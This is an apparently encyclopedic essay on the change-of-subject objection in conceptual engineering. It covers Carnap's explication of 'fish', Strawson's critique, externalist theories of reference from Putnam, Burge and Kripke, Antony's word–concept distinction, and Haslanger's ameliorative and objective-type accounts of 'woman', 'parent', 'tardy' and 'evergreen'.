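# Reference-preserving replies to the change-of-subject objection in conceptual engineering

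## Revising a concept and fixing what a word refers to

Conceptual engineering is the work of assessing and improving the words or concepts people think with, instead of only describing them. In *Conceptual Engineering*, Cappelen (2018) argues that this is worth doing because a word could have had many meanings close to its actual one, and nobody has a good reason to think it ended up with the best of them. People outside philosophy do this too. Cappelen remarks that if an all-knowing god announced that the English word "torture" does not cover waterboarding, people would hardly stop arguing about whether waterboarding is torture, which suggests that they care about what the word *should* mean.

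In *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, Koch (2021) says that one can introduce a new concept, eliminate an old one, or re-engineer one already in use. Re-engineering raises the change-of-subject objection. If someone asks what knowledge is and a philosopher answers with an improved definition of "knowledge", the questioner may fairly wonder whether the question has been answered. Some defenders of revision reply that the improved definition describes what the word referred to all along, so the question and the answer are about the same thing. Whether they can be right depends on what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.

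### Carnap's fish

The usual starting point is the method of explication developed by Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist. Carnap (1950), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the first chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, described it as replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the work into two phases. The explicator first clarifies, informally and with examples, which use of the old word is at issue, such as the cook's use of "salt" rather than the chemist's broader one. The explicator then lays down explicit rules for the new concept, in this case "sodium chloride".

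Carnap judged the new concept by four standards. It should be similar enough to the old one to serve in most of the cases where people have used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it figures in many general laws. It should also be simple, but this counts only once the other three standards are met. Since the old concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is *correct*. One can ask only how satisfactory it is and whether another would be better.

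Carnap's own example is "fish". He wrote that in everyday speech the word once meant roughly "animal that lives in water" and included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, which Carnap called "piscis" to keep the two apart. Animals that live in water have little else in common, whereas zoologists can state many general truths about the narrower group. But the facts did not force the choice. Carnap pointed out that zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that kept the whales and seals and stayed closer to ordinary speech. They chose "piscis" because they expected it to be more fruitful.

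So did "fish" exclude whales all along? Carnap's answer is no. He warned against saying that zoology had refuted an old belief that whales are fish. People who applied the old word to whales applied it quite correctly, and what the zoologists changed was a rule of language, although factual discoveries gave them their motive. (This is the kind of replacement that Peter Strawson, in 1963, accused of changing the subject.)

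Carnap goes directly from what people *understood* by "fish" to what the word correctly applied to. That step is justified only if a word refers to whatever fits speakers' understanding of it, and he does not argue for this assumption in the passage. Most replies to Strawson that appeal to reference begin by denying it.

The answer may differ from word to word, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers "planet" as a second example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. It sounds much odder to say that schoolbooks of 1990 were mistaken in listing nine planets than to say that a sailor of 1700 was mistaken about whales, yet the two cases are alike on Carnap's account.

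Carnap focused mainly on the needs of science, but concepts can serve other purposes. *What Are We Talking About?* (Haslanger 2005) describes ameliorative analysis, in which a philosopher asks what the point of having a concept is and which concept, if any, would serve that purpose best. The purpose can be political. Haslanger's main examples are race and gender, and she asks which concepts of them people need in order to see and undo injustice.

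### Extension, intension and referent

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of rabbits. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, shows why meaning is more than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings.

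The two phrases differ in intension. A phrase's intension is what it applies to in every possible situation, not just the actual one, so Cappelen treats it as a function from situations to extensions. There could be an animal with a heart and no kidney, and in a situation that contains one, the two phrases apply to different sets. Many philosophical revisions are this fine-grained. By Cappelen's count, the literature on "knows" contains hundreds of proposed definitions that differ only over some strange imagined case.

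A word's referent is the thing, kind or property in the world that the word is about. "Aristotle" refers to a man, and "fish" refers to a kind of animal. A kind is different from the set of its present members, because the kind stays the same when the set grows, as it does whenever a carp hatches.

The claim that "water" refers to H2O belongs to semantics. Metasemantics is the theory of which facts about speakers and their surroundings give the word that referent. Two people can agree on what a word refers to but disagree about what gave it that referent.

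### From descriptions to surroundings

Carnap's remark about whales relies on the older metasemantic view, which holds that competent speakers associate a description with a word and the word refers to whatever fits that description. For "water", the description might be "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes". The view is appealing because it explains how speakers can know what they are talking about. But it also makes reference easy to lose, because replacing the description with a better one gives the word a new referent unless both descriptions happen to pick out the same thing.

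Semantic externalism is the view that a speaker's mental states may not always, or not fully, determine what a referring expression means (Raatikainen 2020, *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*); factors outside the mind also contribute. Three thought experiments from the 1970s were used to argue for this view, each involving a different outside factor.

Hilary Putnam argues that what a word refers to depends partly on the physical world. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and oceans contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In about 1750, no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Suppose that a typical speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth matched in every thought and feeling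 at that time, and associated the same descriptions with "water". Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word still applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ. If so, a speaker's mental state does not by itself determine what the word applies to.

Putnam rejects the view that "water" covered both H2O and XYZ in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed it, as Carnap's treatment of "fish" would suggest. His argument rests on how people explain such a word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the stuff in it is *the same liquid* as most of what the community calls "water", and takes the explanation back if the glass turns out to hold gin. Something is therefore water if it is the same liquid as the sample, and it may take any amount of research to find out which things are. Putnam grants that an English speaker of 1750 might well have called XYZ "water", but he holds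 that the speaker would have been wrong about which liquids are the same and would still have meant what we mean.

If "fish" refers to whatever is the same kind of animal as a sample cod, just as "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the sample in a glass, then whales were never fish, whatever anyone thought in 1700. But that conclusion depends on what "the same kind" means. For liquids, it is fairly natural to let chemistry decide. For "fish", speakers might have meant animals with the same sort of body, which excludes whales, or animals with the same sort of life, which includes them. Pointing at a cod does not settle which they meant, so externalism about "fish" still needs some further fact about what earlier speakers were doing with the word.

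For Tyler Burge, the community helps determine what a word refers to. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and holds many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers, that it comes in various kinds, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

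Next, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his pains and his history of hearing and saying the word are unchanged up to the visit to the doctor, but doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen there also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. In that community, the man's word does not mean arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so Burge attributes the difference in what he thinks to his social surroundings.

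The man could have corrected his mistake by checking any dictionary, so the case does not depend on hidden chemistry. He accepts the correction at once, as people do when they think they are using a common word and not a private one. Putnam gives a similar example. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and he says his concept of an elm is just like his concept of a beech, but his word "elm" still applies to elms, as everyone else's does.

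Burge's case and Putnam's support opposite conclusions about whales. If standard usage of "fish" excludes whales, a lone speaker who calls a whale a fish is wrong, like Burge's patient. But if the whole community, dictionaries included, counts whales as fish, Burge's case gives no reason to call anyone mistaken. A community can also be divided, as New York was in 1818, when a jury had to decide whether whales were fish in a dispute over whale oil.

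Saul Kripke argued that a name's history helps fix what it refers to. In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, he described a speaker who knows only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man named Schmidt actually found the proof and Gödel stole it. The speaker's description then fits Schmidt, but when she uses the name "Gödel" she is still talking about Gödel, and her belief about him is false.

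On Kripke's account, a name's reference is passed along a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who adopt it, intending to refer to the same person, and pass it on in turn. A speaker much later in the chain still refers to that person, even if most of what she has heard about them is wrong. The account also applies to kind terms. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes the general theory, on which an initial dubbing fixes the reference of a kind term and the participants pass on the ability to refer when they use the term to communicate.

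The theory also allows for "groundings" after the dubbing, when speakers apply the word afresh to things in front of them. These later groundings matter because a word's reference can shift as it passes from speaker to speaker. "Madagascar" seems to have begun as a name for part of the African mainland, and it became the name of the island through Europeans who did not intend to change what it referred to. So intending to use a word as before does not guarantee that it keeps its referent.

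On this view, whether the word "fish" applied to whales depends on which animals the first people to use it had in front of them and what they took themselves to be naming. If the animals were cod and herring, and the speakers were naming that kind of animal, the word excluded whales from the beginning. If there was a porpoise among them, the case is much less clear. Nobody has a record of the occasion, and there may have been no single occasion.

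### A shorthand for the dispute

It helps to have a compact way of writing down what these views disagree about. The following formula is a bookkeeping device and belongs to none of the philosophers discussed here:

R = M(U, W)

R is the referent. U is the use of the word: what speakers say and believe, which samples they point to, and whom they defer to. W is the facts about the world, including undiscovered ones. M is the metasemantic rule that determines R from U and W. On the description view, M takes a description from U, and R is whatever fits that description, given W. On Putnam's view, M takes a sample and a relation of sameness from U, and W determines what else bears that relation to the sample. In Burge's example, U also includes the standards of the whole community, and in Kripke's it includes a history.

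A revision changes the use of a word, say from U₁ to U₂. It preserves reference when

M(U₁, W) = M(U₂, W).

W is the same on both sides, because whales had no gills in 1700 either. People's knowledge of whales changed, but that knowledge belongs to U. M must also be the same on both sides, so we can't interpret the old word by its description and the new one by its samples, or the reverse. The equation concerns the kind or property, not just its present members, so a new definition that merely happened to cover exactly the same animals would not pass, for the same reason as in the example of hearts and kidneys.

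In the "fish" example, if M determines the referent by description, U₁ yields the animals that live in water and U₂ yields the cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, so the referent has changed. If M determines it by samples, with a cod as the sample and sameness of body as the relation, U₁ and U₂ yield the same kind, and the zoologists discovered something about what people had been calling "fish" for centuries. The revision is the same in both cases, so one cannot tell whether it keeps the referent just by comparing the old and new definitions.

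Defenders of revision disagree mostly about M. Haslanger, for instance, extends the rule for samples from natural kinds to what she calls objective types, which can be social. They also disagree about which periods of a word's use U includes. It might include only speakers' current use, or it might reach back to the first samples, as it does for Kripke. Some philosophers also include later use, and on that view Carnap's point about the zoologists' freedom of choice matters. The zoologists could have chosen an exact concept of fish that included whales. If later use counts, then what a sailor meant by "fish" in 1700 may have depended partly on a choice that zoologists had yet to make.

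## The view that revision changes the subject

Strawson made his accusation in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy, which also included replies by Carnap. His essay compares Carnap's method of clarifying a concept, explication, with his own, which is to describe how people use the concept in everyday life. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, note that Strawson was willing to let scientists replace vague concepts with exact ones for scientific purposes. He objected to offering the exact concept to someone with a philosophical question. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart.

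Strawson thought explication was like giving a physiology textbook to a man who wants to understand love and grief. The textbook may be excellent, but it doesn't answer his question. He argued that people use everyday concepts for many purposes, such as pleading in court, judging someone's character, or describing how things look and feel, and that a concept built for science serves far fewer of them. To lay down rules for the scientific concept is therefore "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

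Later writers often reduce Strawson's essay to the quick objection that explication is irrelevant to philosophy. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (Pinder 2017) argues that this is unfair, because Strawson had a definite idea of what a philosophical problem is. For him, a problem arises when someone reflects on a concept and reaches a conclusion that looks unacceptable through steps that each look right. A sceptic about knowledge, for example, may reason that some dreams are just like waking experience, so I don't know that I'm not dreaming, so I don't know that I'm sitting in my armchair. To solve the problem, one must find the bad step (or show that the conclusion is acceptable after all) and explain why things seemed otherwise.

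Pinder spells out an example that Strawson only sketches. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is wrong, so the plate apparently has neither property. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", defined by thermometers, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations and at least one of Jessica and Luke is mistaken about the temperature. But the puzzle disappears only because nobody can state it in the new vocabulary. We still don't know whether the plate is *warm*, or why it seemed odd to call either of them mistaken about that.

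So Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies fairly narrowly, to replacing the concept that causes the problem with one designed for science. He thought precise concepts designed to stay close to ordinary ones can help, but that most of the help comes from the accompanying explanation of how the ordinary concept works. The charge does not apply to a philosopher who introduces an exact concept while keeping the old one in use.

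Pinder accepts that replacing a troublesome concept with a scientific one will typically change the subject, but argues that it need not if the original puzzle comes up again in the new terms. Suppose we replace "knowledge" with a precise concept whose standards vary with the conversation. Each step of the sceptical argument then holds in some conversation, though the whole argument is not valid in any single one. The new concept might even explain the puzzle, since we may have missed a shift in standards halfway through the argument.

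### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that everyday and scientific concepts lie on a continuum, and that Strawson had distinguished them too sharply. This reply does little to weaken Strawson's objection because, as Schroeder and Preston observe, he can agree that the difference is one of degree, and "knowledge" and "justice" would still be words that almost everyone uses.

Carnap also denied that people with philosophical problems know perfectly well how to use the words that trouble them. He thought they often deceive themselves about this, and that the trouble shows when ordinary usage leads to contradictions. His example was Zeno's paradoxes, the ancient Greek arguments that seem to prove that nothing moves. Schroeder and Preston reply that ordinary talk of motion was working well until a philosopher misinterpreted it. They add that someone who can't give a correct account of a word's meaning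 may still be able to use the word well.

That seems right about motion, but some words cause problems even outside philosophy. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, the everyday concept of a planet did not settle whether it was a tenth planet. Carnap's diagnosis fits that case much better than it fits Zeno's paradoxes.

The best-known part of Carnap's reply to Strawson is an analogy. A natural language, he wrote, is like a crude pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but some jobs need a special tool such as a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who defends explication himself, pointed out that the analogy fails because Strawson's philosopher is puzzled by an everyday concept and so has a problem about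 the pocketknife, which the bacteriologist never had.

Pinder notes that Maher's answer works only if the philosopher is interested in the concept rather than what it is about. Someone who wants to understand knowledge itself, rather than our concept of it, is more like the bacteriologist, who cares about bacteria and welcomes any tool that shows them better. For that person, Carnap's analogy holds as long as both tools are pointed at the same bacteria. Carnap did not argue that they are and, given what he said about whales and the old word "fish", he did not want to argue it.

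Maher tries a different defence. We can find out whether an ordinary sentence is true by constructing an exact counterpart, proving or disproving it, and then checking whether the result carries over. One example is the question of whether finding something that is both F and G confirms the law that all Fs are G. Formal definitions of confirmation depend on background evidence, so anyone who tries to state the question formally discovers that the ordinary question was ambiguous. Maher then argues that, with no background evidence, the answer is no.

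Schroeder and Preston object with a dilemma. If the exact concept differs much from the ordinary one, the proof probably depends on the difference and won't carry over. If it differs very little, we could have argued in ordinary terms from the start. The second half overlooks the value of noticing the ambiguity, which the attempt at exactness revealed. But Maher's method requires the ordinary concept to stay in use, because the result has to carry over to it. The method therefore doesn't support replacing that concept or giving the old word a new definition.

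### The argument in premises

Cappelen extends Strawson's objection from Carnap's scientific replacements to any proposal that changes the extension or intension of an existing word. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, illustrate the difference between changing one's views about a subject and changing the subject. The political philosopher John Rawls changed his views about justice over his lifetime, but he was discussing justice throughout. If everybody accepted a proposal that "justice" should mean shoes, however, people who used the word would then be talking about shoes. According to the objection, a philosopher's revised definition also changes the subject, though less drastically.

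The argument can be set out like this:

1. Someone asks a question about Fs, using the word "F" with a certain intension.
2. A philosopher revises the accepted definition or use of "F", and answers with the revised word.
3. A change in the accepted definition or use of a word changes its intension.
4. If the intension has changed, the answer is about something other than what the question was about.
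5. An answer about something else does not answer the question.
6. So the philosopher has not answered the question.

Premise 5 is hard to deny, but premise 4 is strict. It implies that two definitions of "knows" that differ only over one far-fetched case are about different things, which most people would find excessive. If we relax premise 4 and say that small changes in intension preserve the subject, then a long enough series of small changes would preserve it too, even a series that led from justice to shoes. Anyone who relaxes premise 4 has to say that sharing a subject is a matter of degree, or find some limit on how far the changes may add up.

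Cases in which someone redefines a word by fiat lend support to premise 3. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson imagines a philosopher who announces that, whatever others mean, he uses "free action" to mean an action whose agent would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. It follows easily that there are free actions, and that they are compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Jackson remarks that this philosopher won't have much of an audience. People who fear that determinism leaves no room for freedom were asking about what *they* call freedom, and he has reached his conclusion by stipulation.

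An old riddle, often credited to Abraham Lincoln, has a similar moral. How many legs does a dog have if you call its tail a leg? The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. If everyone started using "leg" for tails as well, the sentence "dogs have five legs" would become true, but nobody would have learned anything about dogs, and four would still be the answer to the question people were asking before the change.

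These cases show that *some* redefinitions change the subject, which is less than premise 3 claims. Jackson's philosopher says outright that he doesn't care what others mean, so he separates his use of the word from the community and its history, which externalists count among the things that fix reference. But a philosopher who proposes a new account of freedom usually intends to go on using the common word, and would withdraw the account if it turned out to be wrong about freedom. (Derek Ball's answer to Jackson goes further, and holds that a definition that wins acceptance can settle what the word meant all along.) Still, anyone who rejects premise 3 should allow that some redefinitions do change the subject. An account of reference on which "leg" kept its referent after people had agreed to use it for tails would be a bad one.

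### Ordinary topics and theories of meaning

Cappelen himself rejects premise 4. He holds that topics are coarser than intensions, so that people can keep discussing the same topic while the intensions of their words change. Part of his evidence is that we readily report two people as having said the same thing even when their words differ somewhat in meaning.

Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that this reply answers the version of the objection that rests on ordinary judgements about whether people are on the same topic and have said the same thing. In Sundell's view, it fails against another version, which rests on philosophical considerations and is stated in theoretical terms.

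A schoolbook from 1990 lists nine planets, and one printed today lists eight. By any ordinary standard, the two books are about the same topic. But if the intension of "planet" changed in 2006, what each book says may be true given what the word meant when it was printed. In that case the books don't contradict each other, so the new one has not corrected the old one. Pointing out that both are about planets doesn't show that they contradict each other.

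The same goes for a philosopher who uses a revised definition of "knowledge" to show that people know a great deal. A sceptic can cheerfully agree that they have plenty of knowledge in the revised sense and go on denying that they have any in the original one. Everyone may call this a conversation about knowledge, and the sceptic's claim is still untouched. (Delia Belleri draws a related distinction between strict and loose subject matter.)

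This explains much of the appeal of saying that the revised definition describes the old referent. If the intension of "knowledge" stayed the same, the philosopher and the sceptic really contradict each other, and one of them is wrong. This reply addresses the theoretical version of the objection directly, but it needs more support than Cappelen's because a few easy judgements about who is on topic won't establish it.

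### Antony on words and concepts

In *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, Louise Antony (2024) agrees with Haslanger that gender is a hierarchy and that justice requires dismantling it. But she argues that we cannot change concepts such as that of a woman, and that politics does not require us to.

Her argument depends on separating words from concepts. Words get their referents by convention, so people can change them, sometimes overnight. Canada's parliament redefined "marriage" to include couples of the same gender, and American states removed the clauses that made it legally impossible for a husband to rape his wife. Antony follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in treating concepts as more like words in an inner language of thought. She thinks research on infants and animals shows that concepts come before public language. In one experiment, rooks worked out, presumably without words, that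 dropping stones into a tube of water would raise a floating grub to within reach.

Suppose someone wants the concept of a woman to apply to different people than it does now. Antony says that to form that intention, she has to have a thought that contains the concept, and in that thought it still has its old referent. She would be thinking something like "*woman* in the old sense should mean *woman* in the new sense", which Antony considers incoherent. She can form an additional, more complicated concept, but this leaves the old one unchanged.

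This is the weakest step. We can coherently want the word "leg" to cover tails, because we can talk *about* a word by putting it in quotation marks. Antony's argument requires that thinkers have no similar way of thinking about their own concepts, or that doing so gives them no control over what the concepts refer to. She may be right about control, but that is a claim about psychology, and the charge of incoherence does not establish it. Her argument also does not rule out a concept's referent drifting without anyone intending it to.

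Antony thinks amelioration is undesirable for a reason close to Jackson's complaint. If we introduced a concept that means, by definition, people in a subordinate position relative to men, then the thought that women in this sense are subordinated would be as empty as the thought that bachelors are unmarried. Feminists want the claim that women are subordinated to be a discovery supported by evidence. Antony thinks they can do their political work with the concepts they already have, by changing laws and what people believe.

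Yet Antony does not accept premise 3 for concepts. She holds that the concept of a woman picks out certain people, whatever anyone believes about it. If it picks out people by their social role, those who deny that trans women are women are mistaken in the same way as someone in the eighteenth century who thought whales were fish. She applies the same reasoning to Haslanger's definition. If it describes the people our concept already picks out, there is no need to revise the concept, and if it doesn't, revision is impossible.

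A defender of revision can accept the first half of that. On this view, revision changes the accepted *account* of what women are, as the accepted account of water changed when chemists found its composition. Whether one calls this revising a concept or correcting a belief matters less than whether the account is true of the same people as before. The defender does give up some freedom, because a definition that must fit an existing referent can be false even if believing it would be useful.

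Antony discusses the word "atom", which once referred to the ultimate constituents of reality. Physicists then discovered that the things they had been calling atoms have parts. Antony thinks there is no answer to whether the word changed its referent or those things turned out not to be atoms, because the tie between words and referents isn't definite enough to settle it. If the same is true of many words, then premise 3 is false of them as it stands, but so is the claim that their referent definitely stayed the same.

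### Losing the concept, the subject or the problem

Losing a concept and changing the subject are different things, though they are easy to confuse. On one theory, a concept's content makes it the concept it is, so any change of content leaves us with a different concept. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye hold instead that a concept's *origin* makes it the concept it is, so the same concept can survive a change in content. On their view, the concepts of the morning star and the evening star are different because they arose separately, although both are concepts of the planet Venus. A person could therefore give up one of these concepts for the other and go on thinking about the same planet. A community could also keep a single concept while its content gradually changed until they were thinking about something else. So whether the old concept has survived doesn't settle whether the subject has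 changed, which is what Strawson's objection is about.

*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises the further worry that a conceptual engineer may keep the subject the same and still not solve the original problem. The paper treats this objection as deeper than Strawson's and offers a response meant to answer both. It also discusses the complaint that conceptual engineers answer questions nobody was asking.

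Scepticism shows how a definition can keep the subject and still leave the original problem unsolved. Suppose that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, and that the word "knowledge" has always referred to this. Then a philosopher who defines it that way has not changed the subject. On that definition, if my eyesight is reliable, I know that I'm in my armchair, even though a vivid dream would feel the same. But Strawson also wanted to know why the sceptic's argument *looks* sound, and the definition doesn't explain that. Keeping the referent ensures that the answer is about the right thing, but somebody still has to show what went wrong in the reasoning that led people to ask the question.

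### The premise about definition and use

Defenders of revision who appeal to reference reject premise 3, which in the notation R = M(U, W) is the claim that changing U changes R. This claim is nearly always true on the description view and often false on externalist ones. A word that still refers to the same kind keeps its intension, because it applies to the members of that kind in every possible situation. McPherson and Plunkett remark that, on many theories of what fixes meaning, a word can keep its intension even when its use changes substantially.

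Pinder points out that Strawson's account of philosophical problems assumes that this sort of externalism is false of the concepts in question. If "knowledge" refers to something in the world, then scepticism is a problem about that thing, and a philosopher may replace our way of thinking about it without changing the subject. But Pinder thinks the replacement will remain open to the objection until someone gives good evidence that the referent is the same. He suspects that gathering this evidence may require a grasp of knowledge that doesn't depend on the new definition, in which case the definition would contribute little. Chemists can test water from the same well that people drank from in 1750, but it is much less obvious what the sample would be for knowledge or gender.

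## Haslanger's reply that the revised analysis describes the existing referent

For gender, the obvious sample is the people whom speakers already call women and men. When Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, published her definition of "woman" in 2000, she declined to say that it captured what anybody meant by the word. In papers from 2005 and 2006, she defended revision by arguing from samples of this sort that a definition like hers could describe what people were already talking about.

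### The definition of "woman"

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, looked for concepts of gender and race that would help people identify and fight injustice. She uses "male" and "female" for sex, and "man" and "woman" for gender, which she treats as a position in society. In brief, a woman on her definition holds a subordinate position in some respect (economic, political, legal or social) and is marked for it by a body that people perceive or imagine to be female.

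The full definition has three conditions. S is a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly, and for the most part, observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's biological role in reproduction;
2. within the dominant ideology of S's society, these features mark S as a person who ought to hold certain kinds of social position, and those positions are in fact subordinate;
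3. S's meeting the first two conditions plays a part in S's systematic subordination, so that S's position is oppressive along at least one dimension and these conditions help to make it so.

Haslanger adds to the second condition that the features motivate and justify S's holding such a position, that is, justify it in the eyes of people who accept the ideology. Her definition of "man" has the same form, with "male" replacing "female" and privilege replacing subordination.

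Since the third condition requires oppression along only one dimension, a rich and powerful person can still be a woman. So can someone who does not have a female body, if others regularly take her to have one and the other conditions hold. A female whom nobody subordinates on account of her sex is not a woman on this definition. Haslanger doubted that there are many such females, if any, and said they would not be counterexamples, because she was defining a category for feminist purposes and they fall outside it. She also accepted that feminists should work towards a day when there are no women, though there would still be females.

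These would be startling claims about the ordinary word, but in 2000 Haslanger did not present them that way. She wrote that she was "not prepared to defend the claim" that talk of gender is really about the social kinds she had defined. She was partly stipulating a meaning, by picking out what feminists need to think about and letting the word refer to it. She added that "if someone else is determined to have those terms, I'll use different ones".

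Haslanger said it was no accident that her definitions point to social kinds that already exist. But a kind can exist without any everyday word referring to it. For example, people who have had to move house because their landlord sold the property have much in common, but English has no word for them.

Haslanger anticipated the change-of-subject objection. She replied at the time that ordinary concepts are vague enough to be stretched, and that a theorist may take over an existing word if its central functions stay the same, for example if the new concept helps explain the main phenomena that people use the word to describe. In a note she warned that this condition only distinguishes revising a concept from starting a different project, and is not a test of sameness of meaning.

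### Three projects and three concepts

Haslanger's definition is social constructionist because it defines a category by something social that its members share, even if most people think that what they share is natural. Philosophers often dismiss such definitions because they clash with ordinary intuitions. By 2005 Haslanger thought that debates about race in particular were stuck on which account could be called an analysis of "our concept", and she answered that an analysis can have more than one thing as its object.

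Philosophers can approach the question "What is knowledge?" through a conceptual, descriptive or ameliorative project. A philosopher with a conceptual project asks what our concept of knowledge is, and adjusts general principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together. A philosopher with a descriptive project starts from paradigm cases, such as Haslanger's knowledge that there is a pencil on her desk or her daughter's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4, and investigates what kind of thing they are, usually with empirical evidence. A philosopher with an ameliorative project, which Haslanger called "analytical" in 2000, starts by asking what the concept is for.

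These projects tend to identify different concepts. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, which they can often find by reflection. The operative concept is the one their practice actually tracks, which takes a descriptive project to find. The target concept is the one they ought to be using.

All three may be the same, but Haslanger is interested in cases where they differ, especially those where people think they are tracking something natural but are tracking something social. She suggests that ideology may work partly by misleading people about the content of their own thoughts. If so, a philosopher who only asks people what they mean will repeat their mistake in the analysis.

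Diaz-Leon (2012) explains in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept* that some philosophers count something as a race only if a natural property unifies it and explains certain features of its members. Since arguably no natural property does that, they conclude that "race" refers to nothing. This argument relies on the manifest concept. If the word instead refers to whatever people track in practice when they use it, there may be races, and they may be social groups.

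### Objective types

Under Putnam's rule, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as a sample. Haslanger extends this rule beyond natural kinds, in a view she calls objective type externalism. Speakers fix a word's reference by pointing to paradigm cases, or by some other means, and implicitly extend the word to everything of the same type as the paradigms. The word then refers to that type even if no one can say what belonging to it requires.

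A group of things is an objective type to the extent that its members have more unity than a random collection, and Haslanger measures unity by similarity. Red things form a type. The things on her desk form a weak one, because all they share is being on the desk. Things can also be similar in how they relate to other things, including people, so a type can be both social and objective. Human beings exactly six feet tall are a natural type, she says, and high school graduates are a social type, but both are objective because what the members share does not depend on how a speaker thinks of them.

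Any set of paradigms belongs to several types. The stuff in Putnam's glass is a liquid, a drink, and something that puts out small fires. Haslanger offers two ways to decide which type a word refers to. Speakers may have specified the *sort* of type they mean, such as a type of liquid or a type of artwork. Otherwise, the word may refer to the most objective type that the paradigms share. Although much depends on this second rule, she presents it tentatively, with "in the default?" in brackets.

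### "Parent", "tardy" and "evergreen"

In 2006 Haslanger published *What Good Are Our Intuitions?*, paired with a reply by the philosopher Jennifer Saul. Its main example is the word "parent". American primary schools send notes home to "Parents", hold Parent Nights and arrange parent–teacher conferences. People tend to assume the word means an immediate progenitor, but the schools intend their invitations for whoever mainly looks after the child, including step-parents, legal guardians, grandparents, aunts, uncles, older siblings and informal substitutes.

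Here the paradigms are the adults whom the school writes to and expects to see. The type they share is the social one of primary caregiver. The error is in people's belief about what "parent" means, and the school makes no mistake when it invites a grandmother who is bringing up her grandson. Haslanger concludes that someone who points this out has not proposed a new meaning for "parent" but has revealed an existing one. (Diaz-Leon objects that one can learn this just by studying whom people would call a parent, with no discovery comparable to the chemistry of water.)

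On Haslanger's account, the constructionist also reveals a shift in usage that speakers may have missed. So the continuity of reference is shorter than it first appears. Suppose that schools a century ago used "parent" only for progenitors, and that the practice gradually broadened. Then the new account of "parent" keeps the word's current referent, but the word has already changed its referent once, without anyone deciding to change it. A philosopher who says that the account describes what "parent" meant *all along* has to say how far back that meaning goes.

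The 2005 paper begins with the everyday word "tardy". In the school district of Haslanger's son Isaac, a pupil is tardy if he reaches his classroom after the 8:25 bell, and pupils who are tardy too often can face suspension. One morning when the family was running late, Isaac told his mother not to worry, because no one is tardy on Wednesdays. His teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period, and she marked anyone who had arrived by then as present. The manifest concept of tardiness was the district's. Under the operative concept in that classroom, a pupil avoided being tardy by arriving by about 8:25 on four days of the week and before 9:00 on Wednesdays.

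What counts as a paradigm depends on whose use we start from. Arriving at 8:40 is a paradigm of tardiness if we start with cases that the public would recognise, and the teacher's sheet is then in error. But if we start with what happens in the classroom, arriving at 8:40 on a Wednesday is not tardy, and anyone who thinks that the district's rule describes the practice is mistaken. In both cases the type is social, since being late means failing to meet an expectation, and no natural science could discover it. Haslanger declines to favour either definition. In the notation R = M(U, W), R differs between the district and the classroom because U does, even if M and W are the same.

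"Evergreen" is a clearer case. Suppose many people in a community think evergreens are plants with needles instead of leaves. Haslanger argues that the word still applies to hollies, rhododendrons and some ivies. There are good reasons to distinguish plants that stay green all winter from plants that don't, and the people in the community who work with plants use the word to track that distinction. The paradigms are the plants that gardeners call evergreens, and the type is plants that stay green all winter. Anyone who refuses to call a holly an evergreen is therefore mistaken, as is anyone who applies the word to a larch, which has needles but drops them in autumn.

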